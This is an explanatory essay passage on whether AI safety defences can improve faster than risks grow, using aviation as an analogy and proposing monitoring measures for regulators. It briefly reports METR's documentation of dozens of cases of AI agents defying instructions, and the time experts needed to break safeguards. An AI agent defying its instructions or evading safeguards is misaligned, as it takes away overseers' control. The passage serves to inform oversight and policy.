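A catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain if the annual risk stays at 1%. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 10%, even if the regime lasts forever. A low starting risk is therefore not enough for a permanent regime, whose defences must improve faster than the dangers grow.

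Aviation shows that a technology can become safer as its use grows. In 2024, Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of dying per airline boarding fell 39-fold, from about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The number of passengers grew more than tenfold over the same period. Investigators learned from each crash, and manufacturers and airlines applied the lessons to every aircraft.

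Some of the same practices are emerging in AI governance. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log every case of agents defying instructions and to have the worst ones investigated in depth. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across the major developers. AI could also speed up the investigations and help fix the flaws they reveal, which is help that aviation's early reformers did not have.

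The comparison with aviation suggests that institutions can learn to reduce risk, but they may not learn fast enough for AI. Airline safety improved by 7% or 8% a year. If AI safety improved at that rate while the number of capable users grew by 10% a year, the total risk would still rise. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience strategy would have to reduce risk much faster than aviation did, at least while AI is improving and spreading as quickly as it is now.

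### How to tell which is growing faster

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the question of whether defensive abilities and safety research will keep pace with dangerous capabilities if AI automates research. Five measures would help answer it.

| Measure | Good sign | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks on networks that AI is defending | Attackers succeed less often with each new generation | AISI's December test had no defenders |
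| Delay between first signs of misbehaviour and a full response | It shrinks | Nearly eight weeks at OpenAI |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards | It keeps rising | Ten minutes, then over seven hours |
| Research that AI does with no human involvement | It grows no faster than people can check it | None at Anthropic in August |
| Share of research computing spent on safety | It rises as AI does more of the research | 6% at Anthropic, for one week |

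A regulator would need these figures from every developer every year, checked by someone outside the company. It would also have to divide incident counts by how much each company uses its agents. Otherwise, a company that doubled its number of agents might look more dangerous even if each agent had become safer. Better monitoring might also make behaviour look worse, because it would find more incidents.

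Anthropic's progress in 2027 should help show whether its speed-up was a single jump or a self-improvement loop. If it was a single jump, the company's models should gain about 30 points on its index that year. If it is a loop as strong as the AI Futures Project's model predicts, they should gain 60 to 75. Regulators would need to see internal models' scores as they came in, because by the time a year-end report arrived, the company could already have built the system that the limit was meant to prevent.
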